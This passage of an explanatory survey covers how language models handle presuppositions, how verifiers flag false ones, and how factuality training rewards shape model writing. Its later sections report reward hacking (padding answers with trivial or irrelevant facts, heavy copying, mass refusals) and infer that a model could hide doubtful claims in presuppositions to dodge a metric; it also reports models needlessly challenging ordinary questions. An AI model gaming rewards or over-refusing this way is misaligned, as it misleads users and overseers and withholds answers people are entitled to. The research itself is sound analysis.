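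Four of the six models agreed less with annotators on news than on fiction or conversation, which is discouraging because news is the closest of the three to explanatory prose. All six agreed less when the subject of the verb was female. The sentences about women and men differed in other ways, so Atwell and colleagues also replaced "someone" with "a man" or "a woman" in simple sentences. GPT-3's accuracy fell from 36% to 30% for "a man" and 28% for "a woman". Most of the drop came from naming either gender, but a checker for biographies would still need testing on sentences about both women and men.

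Conditionals are harder still. On CONFER, GPT-4o chose the right label 64% of the time without examples and 66% with them. Without examples, it recognised only 54% of presuppositions like "John has a sister" in "If John flies to Toronto, his sister will pick him up at the airport", and Llama 3 8B recognised 12%. But Azin and colleagues asked the models whether the presupposition *must* be true if the conditional is. Under the theory behind the proviso problem, it needn't be, so some of these errors may come from models following the instruction literally.

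In the 2026 study with the example about Theo's wife, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two older models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, matched every human label on 900 conditionals. Azin and colleagues then changed the trigger phrase so that it no longer supported the original presupposition. For example, "If Nadia attends the conference, she'll never watch Titanic again" gives no reason to think that Nadia has seen *Star Wars*. After training on CONFER, all four models in the study got fewer than 4% of the altered "again" sentences right, because they still accepted the original presupposition. They seem to have relied on the trigger's position rather than its meaning. A filter with this fault would approve a garbled entry as readily as a correct one. The two newer models had only about a billion parameters each, so larger models may well do better.

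The other 2026 study compared models with 120 people. The participants gave lower ratings after an irrelevant "if" clause, as in "If Sara likes coffee, she'll bring her wetsuit". GPT-5 gave higher ones, which is closer to what linguistics textbooks predict. Its average rating, out of 7, was 6.5 after an irrelevant clause and 5.8 after a relevant one. Its ratings of individual sentences had no reliable correlation with people's, while those of the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B had a weak one (0.25). Azin and colleagues treat this as poor alignment with human judgement, but it does little harm in a checker, because an annotator would also write down "Sara has a wetsuit" and mark it as weak. GPT-5 would be less useful for deciding which entries are weak.

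Training on the specific task can help a great deal. Gregori, Paci and Saccone (2026), in *IMPOLS at EVALITA 2026*, report a competition to detect questionable implicit content in 813 excerpts from Italian political speeches, about half of which contained some. Two trained systems reached F1 scores of 0.95 and 0.91, compared with 0.46 for a 7-billion-parameter model given only a simple prompt. The winner had just 130 million parameters, which suggests that the two kinds of excerpt may differ in some superficial way. Gregori and colleagues analysed 37 errors by the runner-up and found that 27 involved presuppositions, 12 of which involved definite descriptions, a category that includes "the" phrases. The organisers had marked the words to classify, so neither system had to find them in the text.

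These tests support using a capable model to draft the list, but none measures how many presuppositions the draft would miss. An evaluator can measure that by having two people annotate a sample of the texts and counting how many of the presuppositions they find are missing from the model's list.

### Writing the list and filtering it

*Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (Kim, Pavlick and colleagues, 2021) presents an early system that generated presuppositions and then verified them. The system was applied to search questions because search engines were answering questions with false presuppositions. In January 2021, for example, Bing answered "When did Marie Curie discover Uranium?" with "1896", although she didn't discover uranium.

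Their generator used rules instead of a language model. It parsed the question, looked for triggers such as "the", a possessive or a factive verb, and filled in a template for each one. "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" became "Some linguist invented the lightbulb". One of the researchers checked 162 presuppositions generated from 53 questions. Of these, 134 (83%) were valid, 18 ungrammatical, and 10 grammatical but not presupposed. The possessive rule, for instance, turned "bachelor's degree" into "Bachelor has degree". It also produced "Estella has mother" from a question about who Pip believes is Estella's mother, because the rules ignored the verb "believe".

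A language model should avoid most of these mistakes, but its errors are harder to predict. A reasonable instruction would be: "List what this sentence takes for granted and would still take for granted if it were negated or turned into a question. Write each item as a full sentence, with names instead of pronouns. Do not correct any facts." Without the last instruction, the model might write that Curie won two Nobel Prizes where the text implies three, removing the error before anyone checks it.

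The instruction should also let the model return an empty list. In their prompt for questions, Wang and colleagues told the model that there would always be at least one presupposition. Nearly every question has one, but if used on ordinary prose, such a prompt would encourage the model to invent presuppositions for sentences that have none worth recording.

The table lists the main choices and the error each is likely to cause. Most of these errors are predictions based on the examples in earlier sections, not measurements.

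| Step | Choice | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| List | Search for a fixed set of triggers | Misses other triggers, and adds claims that the sentence doesn't presuppose |
| List | Ask for everything taken for granted | Adds trivia and invented assumptions |
| List | Show the model one sentence at a time | Loses what "she" or "too" refers to |
| List | Show it the whole text at once | Skips presuppositions, especially in long texts |
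| Filter | Delete claims that something exists | Loses invented papers and court cases |
| Filter | Merge entries with similar wording | Merges "two Nobel Prizes" with "three Nobel Prizes" |
| Filter | Keep only what the sentence entails | Loses presuppositions of questions and some negated sentences |
| Verify | Treat unsupported claims as false | Flags true claims about obscure subjects |
| Verify | Treat only contradicted claims as false | Misses inventions that nobody has denied |
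| Report | Combine assertions and presuppositions | Hides which kind of claim is wrong |

A good compromise when listing presuppositions is to show the model the whole text but ask about one sentence at a time. The filter should treat two presuppositions as duplicates only if each entails the other. It should also compare the presuppositions with the asserted claims, so that when a presupposition only repeats an asserted error, the report can link the two.

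A model asked only to delete "obvious" presuppositions might delete false claims about existence along with trivial ones. "Paris exists" can be deleted safely, but "There was a ruling in *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*" has the same form and is false. Looking names up in an encyclopedia or a database of court cases would distinguish the two.

### Verifying each entry

A verifier can introduce a new presupposition through the way it frames its task. Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025), in *If We May De-Presuppose*, give the example "A Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928". A model that breaks this claim into questions may generate "Which Bollywood movie has won the Oscar in 1928?", which presupposes that one did and that there were Oscars that year, although the first awards were in 1929.

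A language model first turns the claim into questions, then rewrites any question that presupposes something. Here the rewritten questions would be, in order, whether there was an Oscar in 1928, whether a Bollywood film won it, and which film that was. Finally, a reasoning model uses the questions and the supplied evidence to decide whether the claim is true.

Roy Dipta and Ferraro tested this on claims from Wikipedia and biomedical research. In their nine main comparisons, the full method was between 0.7 and 6.6 percentage points more accurate than a model that reasoned without questions. But most of the gain came from splitting the claim into questions. Removing the presuppositions from those questions changed accuracy by between −1.8 and +1.0 points, averaging about +0.25, which doesn't support the paper's statement that removing them "consistently improves performance".

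That small average doesn't rule out a larger benefit for claims with a false presupposition, because the two datasets weren't chosen to include such claims and may contain few. The researchers also didn't check by hand whether the rewritten questions were free of presuppositions. The safest way to check a list of presuppositions is to ask a plain yes-or-no question about each one, such as "Did Marie Curie move to the United States during the First World War?"

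Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a model to break complex claims into subquestions, including ones that a claim only implies. FactKG, a 2023 dataset of claims to check against a database of linked facts, includes some claims phrased so that they presuppose the fact being checked. These claims, like those in Roy Dipta and Ferraro's tests, don't come from models' free-form answers.

Lyu and colleagues (2025) proposed fact-checking text by verifying its presuppositions recursively, including the presuppositions of other presuppositions. For example, "Curie did not regret giving away the money from her third Nobel Prize" presupposes that she gave that money away, which itself presupposes that she won a third prize. If only the longer claim is checked, the verifier has to detect that the single word "third" is wrong. A second round of extraction lets the system check the false claim of a third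 prize separately, but each round can also introduce errors.

Even people find it hard to judge whether a source supports a presupposition. Kim and colleagues had two annotators decide whether each of 462 presuppositions was stated or implied on a given Wikipedia page. Their agreement was 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect. Sources also rarely mention that something didn't happen or doesn't exist. Mars, the confectionery company, has no stock symbol because it isn't publicly traded, but an article about the company may not mention this. If a verifier finds no support for "Mars has a stock symbol", it still has to determine whether the claim is false or the search failed.

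### When checking makes answers worse

Wang and colleagues showed in August 2026 how much damage a weak verifier can do. They asked whether methods for catching false presuppositions in users' questions also made models worse at answering ordinary questions. They used four sets of questions, each with both kinds:

- CREPE has real questions from Reddit.
- (QA)² has questions typed into a search engine.
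- Syn-QA² has artificial pairs built from a database. Swapping one name makes a false version, such as "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?"
- Cancer-Myth has questions about cancer that a language model wrote from common myths and physicians verified.

The methods ranged from just answering the question to listing its presuppositions and checking each one. Where a method used outside evidence, the researchers varied the amount from none to every available passage, and they also gave Gemini 3 Flash access to web search. Gemini then scored all the replies from 1 to 5, where 5 meant fully correcting a false presupposition or, if the question was an ordinary one, answering it normally without a needless objection.

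The table gives the share of Gemini 3 Flash's own replies that scored 5 when it had no outside evidence.

| Method | Cancer-Myth: false premise corrected | Cancer-Myth: ordinary question answered normally | CREPE: false premise corrected | CREPE: ordinary question answered normally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 29% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| List presuppositions, check each, then answer | 57% | 63% | 70% | 93% |
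| First decide whether the question has a false assumption | 92% | 5% | 81% | 37% |
| Use a prompt tuned on false-premise questions | 97% | 21% | 81% | 78% |
| Use a prompt tuned on both kinds | 50% | 96% | 81% | 86% |

Having the model first check whether the question contains a false assumption did the most damage. If the model wrongly detects one, its next instruction is still to explain what is wrong with the question, so the user doesn't get an ordinary answer.

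To estimate the overall effect, Wang and colleagues weighted the two average scores by how common each kind of question seems to be in real use:

V = 0.13 × V(false premise) + 0.87 × V(ordinary).

On this measure, they found that answering directly was the best method. For Gemini on Cancer-Myth without evidence, the percentages behind the table give scores of 4.63 for answering directly, 3.80 for listing and checking, and 1.66 for deciding first. The prompt tuned on both kinds of question scores 4.65, practically the same as answering directly, and corrects many more false premises. On CREPE, it scores lower than answering directly, 4.56 against 4.85.

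The formula counts a point lost on a false-premise question the same as a point lost on an ordinary one. In medicine, endorsing a myth may be much worse than raising a needless objection. On the Cancer-Myth figures, listing and checking presuppositions would match answering directly only if a point on a false-premise question mattered about seven times as much as a point on an ordinary one. Questions about cancer may also rest on false beliefs more often than questions in the general sample, where 13% did, as the researchers point out.

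To find out which step was at fault, the researchers skipped the listing step and gave the verifiers correctly written presuppositions. The verifiers still rejected many true ones. The table shows each model's results on Syn-QA², which has 300 true and 300 false presuppositions, using the evidence setting that worked best for that model on the true ones.

| Verifier | Evidence | False presuppositions rejected | True presuppositions accepted |
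|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Web search | 93.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | Four passages | 95.0% | 44.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | Four passages | 81.7% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Four passages | 96.7% | 32.0% |

A verifier that rejected everything would score 100% on false presuppositions, so the high figures for them are less impressive than they look. More evidence didn't reliably help. Llama accepted 22.7% of true presuppositions with no passages, 44.3% with four and only 12.7% with all the passages. More reasoning didn't reliably help either. When Gemini had four passages, more reasoning lowered its acceptance rate for true presuppositions from 67.7% to 53.0%.

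Results on Cancer-Myth were worse, and no verifier accepted even half of the true presuppositions. But one researcher wrote out these presuppositions without checking that each was true. In one question, a user says that an oncologist recommended ending his wife's pregnancy so that she could be treated for breast cancer. The recorded presupposition is that ending the pregnancy is recommended for breast cancer treatment. A verifier could reasonably reject that as a general statement, so some of the apparent false alarms may be correct rejections, which makes Syn-QA² the more reliable measure.

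The verifiers had to answer "true" or "false", and couldn't say that the evidence was inconclusive. Wang and colleagues conclude that the verifiers tend to reject whatever they can't prove. The study didn't test the obvious alternative of allowing a third answer, "unresolved".

### Why most flags can be wrong

A verifier that is right most of the time can still produce mostly false alarms if nearly all the presuppositions it checks are true. Let π be the share of presuppositions that are false, d the share of false ones that the verifier flags, and f the share of true ones that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are correct is

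πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Suppose a set of model answers contains 1,000 presuppositions and 20 of them (2%, again a guess) are false. The first two rows use the verifiers' results on Syn-QA², and the last row shows a hypothetical verifier for comparison.

| Verifier | False presuppositions flagged (of 20) | True presuppositions flagged (of 980) | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash with web search | 19 | 232 | 7% |
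| Llama 3 8B with four passages | 19 | 546 | 3% |
| Hypothetical: d = 90%, f = 1% | 18 | 10 | 65% |

The hypothetical verifier misses one more error than the other two but is far more useful. With Gemini's detection rate, f would have to fall from 23.7% to about 1.9% for half the flags to be correct. Half would also be correct at the current f if about 20% of all presuppositions were false, but a checker would add little to a text with that many errors.

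False alarms also add up when a text has several presuppositions. If a question has three true presuppositions and Gemini's mistakes are independent, it would flag at least one 56% of the time. In a long answer with 25 true presuppositions, it would flag about six. A system that rewrote the answer after every flag would probably introduce more errors than it removed.

Ordinary text may not be this difficult. The questions in Syn-QA² are about individual database entries, many of them obscure, whereas those in CREPE are about everyday subjects. When Gemini listed and checked the presuppositions of CREPE questions, it still answered 93% of the ordinary ones normally. But it fully corrected no more false premises than when it answered directly, so the checking did slight harm and had no clear benefit. All these figures come from tests on questions, some real and some artificial, and they could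 differ for biographies or work reports that a model writes.

### Using an imperfect checker

Requiring two verifiers to agree before flagging a presupposition would reduce false alarms. If both had Gemini's error rates and made their mistakes independently, both would flag 18 of the 20 false presuppositions and 55 of the 980 true ones, so 24% of the flags would be correct. In practice they would tend to get the same obscure facts wrong, so the gain would be smaller.

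An evaluator who wants only the overall error rate might hope to correct for false alarms statistically. If the verifier flags a share q of all presuppositions, the estimated share that is false is

(q − f) / (d − f).

In the example, Gemini flags 25.1%, and the formula recovers the correct 2%. But an error of one percentage point in f shifts the estimate by about 1.4 points, which is most of the rate being measured. If f is estimated from only 300 true presuppositions, as in Syn-QA², its 95% margin of error is 4.8 points, enough to shift the estimate by nearly 7 points. To get the estimate within 0.4 points, an evaluator would need about 85,000 true presuppositions just to measure f. Under the same assumptions, people could reach the same precision by directly checking a random sample of about 4,700 presuppositions, so a verifier this error-prone saves no work.

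It is more useful for finding individual errors. If people reviewed only what Gemini flagged in the example, they would read 251 entries instead of 1,000 and find 19 of the 20 errors. They would still miss any false presupposition the model left off its list, so they should also read a random sample of complete texts.

For each flagged entry, the report should show the original sentence, the trigger, the presupposition written in full, the evidence, and a verdict of supported, contradicted or unresolved. For the Curie passage, a reviewer would see the trigger "regret" next to the presupposition "Marie Curie moved to the United States during the First World War".

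## Training models against presupposed falsehoods

A checker's false alarms waste an editor's time, and if the checker also supplies the reward in training, they change how the model writes. Researchers now make models more factual mainly by training them on the scores of claim-decomposition metrics or similar checks. A metric that overlooks presupposed errors doesn't train a model to stop making them. It might even train the model to presuppose doubtful claims instead of asserting them, though nobody seems to have tested this.

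### How factuality training works

One method uses preference pairs. Researchers sample several answers to the same prompt, score each for factuality, and train the model to prefer a higher-scoring answer to a lower-scoring one, usually with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The other is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers throughout training and becomes more or less likely to write similar ones depending on the reward each receives.

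The first methods used preference pairs. In 2023, Tian and colleagues' FactTune ranked a model's own answers by FActScore. FLAME (2024) ranked answers to fact-seeking prompts by factual precision and answers to other prompts by how well they followed instructions. FactAlign (2024) labelled both whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried both methods on Llama 3.1 8B. To make preference pairs, they sampled ten answers per prompt, scored them with VeriScore and chose the two that differed most in factual precision. The difference had to exceed 10 percentage points. The two answers also had to be within about 10% of each other in length, because otherwise the model learns simply to write less. For reinforcement learning, the reward was

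R = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW,

where T is the number of claims extracted, F is the number that the evidence supports, and W is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to a reference model's answer and 0 otherwise. The three terms stand for precision, detail and relevance. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often another model preferred the answer to the original Llama's.

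| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Preference pairs | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) checked answers without splitting them into separate claims. Their verifier compares the whole answer with retrieved documents and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. This reward cut the share of unsupported claims in Qwen3 8B's long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%, compared with 40.6% for a VeriScore reward and 53.4% for preference pairs. The VeriScore reward also lowered the model's score on a test of general chat quality from 54.7 to 42.2, while the all-or-nothing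 reward lowered it only to 53.9.

Other researchers may struggle to repeat these gains. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained Llama 3.1 8B with five published methods, including the one from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, and compared them on the same tests. The only real improvement to reach statistical significance was a small one in a biography score. But they gave the Chen and Kulikov method only a tenth of its published training, so their result doesn't show that the full version fails.

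### Raising the score without being more accurate

Models can easily inflate their factual precision by repeating obvious facts. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked a model to state something obviously true about the footballer Adil Rami and repeat it in different words. It replied that he was a professional player, was part of a squad and played in a league. Models trained to write like this can score over 80% on factual precision while giving almost no information.

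Their remedy, Core, filters the claims before anyone checks them. It picks the set with the greatest total weight in which no claim entails another. The weight of a claim c is

w(c) = −log P(c | H),

where H is a list of things true of almost anyone, such as "X is a person" and "X exists". Claims that are easy to predict from H therefore count for little.

Core wasn't designed for presuppositions and could hide some presupposed errors. "Curie directed a laboratory after winning her third Nobel Prize" entails "Curie won a third Nobel Prize", so Core can't keep both claims. If it keeps the longer one, the verifier has to notice that "third" is wrong. Core might also give little weight to the claim that an invented court ruling exists, because it resembles the generic claim "X exists".

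Models also learn shortcuts during training. In an early experiment by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The same problem appears on a larger scale in their table, where adding a reward for detail raised precision and detail but lowered the win rate to 36.9%. Amatya and colleagues confirmed that this kind of reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims. They found such claims in 36% of the biographies written by the model they trained with this reward. The claims were at least as common with the other methods that produced long answers, so although the reward favors irrelevant claims, these results don't show that the model learned to add them because of it.

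Penalising one shortcut can lead a model to take another. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 9B to answer questions from supplied passages, rewarding it for the share of its sentences that were supported. The proportion of text copied from the passages rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. When they added a penalty for copying, the model copied much less but declined 64.5% of the questions, up from 6.1% before training.

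None of these experiments tested presuppositions, so the following is an inference. Suppose a model is unsure whether Curie moved to the United States during the First World War. It can assert the move, leave it out, or presuppose it by writing that she "did not regret" moving. A reward based only on assertions penalises the first option if the claim is false and scores the other two equally. Anything else in the reward that favours fuller answers could then lead the model to presuppose the move.

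A relevance judge might do that. In one example from Chen, Asai and colleagues, correcting a factual error in a detailed answer raised a language model's rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) also cites two studies in which feedback from evaluators who couldn't fully check a claim taught models to mislead.

The effect is probably small. Training can only reinforce sentences the model already writes sometimes, and leaving out a doubtful claim is at least as easy as rewording it. Moving an error into an "after" clause also doesn't help if the decomposer still lists it, so the risk is greater for negated sentences, questions and factive verbs, where the decomposer is more likely to miss the error.

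Checking the whole answer at once avoids the extraction problem but can still miss false presuppositions. The verifier in *Train for Truth* accepts anything the documents don't contradict, so a false presupposition about Curie's wartime move passes unless a document mentions where she spent the war.

The published results don't show whether training made the model drop doubtful claims or presuppose them instead. After training with the all-or-nothing reward, Qwen3 8B's biographies contained an average of 13.6 claims instead of 30.0, while the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after). The natural reading is that the model dropped claims it was unsure of. But if the claim extractor misses some presuppositions, presupposing doubtful claims instead of asserting them would also have lowered the count.

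### Training on questions with false presuppositions

The most direct approach is to train a model on users' mistaken questions, and its main risk is needless correction. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on questions about cancer that contained false premises, mixed with ordinary questions from a different dataset. Training raised the share of false premises in the test questions that the model fully corrected from 1% to 62%. But the trained model also wrongly challenged all of the ordinary cancer questions, which it had answered normally before.

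The training data probably made this worse. Every cancer question in it had a false premise, so the model could learn to object whenever a user mentioned cancer. This kind of training could still work, but the result shows that each false-premise question needs an ordinary counterpart on the same subject.

Penalizing needless objections helps. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) used reinforcement learning on a mix of answerable questions and unanswerable ones, which lacked necessary information or rested on a false premise. On an answerable question, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one earned 0, and "I don't know" lost 1. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, plus 0.7 if the model correctly explained the problem. The table shows the effect on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

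| Model | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: problem correctly explained | Answerable: wrongly declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.4% | 0.6% | 18.8% |
| Trained, no penalty for wrongly declining | 82.4% | 63.8% | 36.2% |
| Trained, with the penalty | 68.1% | 55.1% | 20.4% |

The penalty removed most of the extra refusals and kept most of the benefit. These figures cover every kind of unanswerable question, so the effect on questions with false premises could differ. Declining is often the wrong response to a false presupposition, because the user may need both a correction and an answer.

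Training prompts should include tasks as well as questions. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) offers 300 false premises for this purpose, such as the premise that Elon Musk is Stanford's president in a request to summarise his educational philosophy. According to its title, routine task requests suppress factual correction, so a model trained only on questions may still write the summary without correcting the premise.

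However well it works, this training may do nothing for the false presuppositions that a model introduces itself.

### Adding presuppositions to the reward

A reward can cover the model's own presuppositions if an extractor lists them separately. The precision term used by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues needs only a small change:

R = F / (1 + F + aA + pP).

F is the number of supported assertions, A the number of asserted errors and P the number of presupposed errors, and a and p are the weights on A and P. True presuppositions earn no credit, because otherwise a model could raise its score with phrases like "the capital of France". A falsehood that the text first asserts and later presupposes should count once, as an asserted error.

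Suppose a model writes three versions of the Curie passage, each with the same six true assertions. One presupposes the third prize and the wartime move, another asserts both, and the last contains neither. The figure in brackets after each reward is its difference from the average of the three rewards. In the form of reinforcement learning that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use, a positive difference makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

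| Version | Blind to presuppositions (a = 1, p = 0) | Equal weights (a = p = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Presupposes both errors | 6/7 = 0.86 (+0.06) | 6/9 = 0.67 (−0.06) |
| Asserts both errors | 6/9 = 0.67 (−0.13) | 6/9 = 0.67 (−0.06) |
| Contains neither error | 6/7 = 0.86 (+0.06) | 6/7 = 0.86 (+0.13) |

The blind reward encourages the version with presupposed errors exactly as much as the correct one, while equal weights encourage only the correct version. With a weight of p = 0.5, the version with presupposed errors would score 0.75 and still beat the one that asserts them.

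Equal weights are appropriate if the extractor is perfect. If it finds 90% of asserted errors but only 60% of presupposed ones, the weight on presupposed errors (p) has to be about 1.5 times the weight on asserted errors (a) for both kinds to lower the reward equally on average. The reward also needs a relevance term, because a model could increase F by making trivial assertions.

False alarms are a bigger difficulty. A longer answer might contain 30 true assertions, 25 true presuppositions and no errors. At Gemini 3 Flash's false-alarm rate, the verifier would flag about six of the presuppositions and lower the reward from 0.97 to 0.81. An answer with two asserted errors and no presuppositions to flag would score 0.91. Training would then favour inaccurate text over accurate text that takes ordinary facts for granted.

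It would also favour stilted prose. A model could avoid the false alarms by writing "There was an institute called the Radium Institute. It was in Paris. It had a laboratory. Marie Curie directed it." Nearly every claim is now an assertion, but a page of this would be tedious to read. A separate reward for readability, like the one in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), might reduce the problem. Penalising only firm presuppositions that the evidence contradicts would be safer, but it would miss some invented papers and events.

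Existing rewards are already quite noisy. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time. Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. An extractor for presuppositions would add its own mistakes.

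Rewarding each sentence separately would at least direct the penalty to the sentence that contains the false presupposition. In standard reinforcement learning, one false presupposition lowers the reward for every sentence in the answer, even the accurate ones. Pham and colleagues instead compare each sentence with all the sentences the model wrote in response to the same question. A sentence earns credit only if it is supported, the model wrote it itself, and it adds information beyond the question. A sentence with a false presupposition could likewise earn no credit. Compared with the untrained models, the trained models had a median 38% lower error rate in their own sentences and wrote a median 46% more supported ones.

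### Pairs that differ in one presupposition

Preference pairs can isolate a single error. The preferred answer might contain "After Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize" and the rejected one "After Marie Curie won her third Nobel Prize", with everything else the same. For a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, DPO minimises

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))]),

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the original model's probability, σ is the logistic function and β sets how far the model may drift from the original. An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. The words before "second" or "third" are identical in both answers, so they cancel. What remains is the changed word and its effect on the words after it.

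The usual way of choosing pairs would never produce this one, because a single presupposed error in an answer with 50 claims changes precision by two percentage points, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues require a difference of at least ten. Researchers would have to make such pairs deliberately, for example by finding a presupposed error in a model's own answer and correcting only that.

*HARVE* (2026) presents 1,203 pairs of answers for testing whether reward models, which score answers during training, detect a deliberate flaw. The bad answer in each pair keeps the length, structure and register of the good one but has one flaw, such as a fake authority. A similar set built around false presuppositions could test whether a reward model detects them before it is used in training.

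If "third" appears only in rejected answers, the model may learn to avoid the word. The training set should therefore include pairs where "third" is correct, such as "After Franklin Roosevelt won his third presidential election" preferred over the same clause with "fifth", since he won four. In some pairs, the preferred answer should presuppose something true and the rejected answer should assert something false, so that the model doesn't learn to avoid presuppositions altogether.

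Even matched pairs can have side effects. When Pham and colleagues used DPO on pairs whose two responses copied almost equally from the source passages, the share of text the model copied still rose from 38.8% to 44.9%. Training on examples about Curie's prizes may also teach a model a fact about Curie and nothing about presuppositions, so the test has to use people and events that aren't in the training pairs.

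### Stating doubtful background openly

A model could instead learn to put background information it is unsure of in a separate sentence: "Curie directed a laboratory in Paris. I think she had won a third Nobel Prize by then, but I'm not certain." The claim is still false, but the reader has a warning and a decomposer can extract the claim from a plain sentence.

This works only if the model can tell which claims are doubtful. Chen, Asai and colleagues offer some encouragement. They trained Qwen3 8B with a reward that treats an admission of uncertainty as error-free. After training, the model answered "I don't know" to 55.2% of a set of short factual questions, and its accuracy on those it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. It was evidently better than chance at recognising what it didn't know, but most of the answers it attempted were still wrong. Nobody seems to have tried the same with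 background claims inside longer answers.

The reward also has to account for hedging. Chen, Asai and colleagues' prompt for extracting claims calls for the factual content behind phrases like "may be" and "might be". A metric that follows it could penalise a hedged error as heavily as a confident one, giving the model no reason to express doubt. If the metric ignored hedged claims, a model could avoid all penalties by hedging everything. A reasonable compromise to test is to penalise hedged errors less than confident ones and have a relevance judge mark down pointless hedging.

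Stating doubt openly also fits what AI companies publicly ask of their models. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, forbids attempts to create false impressions, whether through lies, technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implicature. In an earlier version of its Model Spec, from February 2025, OpenAI told models not to mislead users by saying things they know to be untrue or by deliberately withholding information that would change the user's understanding.

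Both rules are about deliberate deception, so a model that mistakenly treats Curie's third prize as a fact hasn't broken either one. But a model that doubts the prize and puts it in an "after" clause to avoid a penalty would violate at least the spirit of both.

Anthropic's document also allows Claude to answer within a framework when the context makes its assumptions clear, for example by explaining what a religious teaching means to believers without endorsing it. A reward that penalises false presuppositions would need the same exception. Otherwise it would penalise a model for writing "Sherlock Holmes's flat in Baker Street" in a summary of a novel, because the phrase presupposes that Holmes had a flat there.
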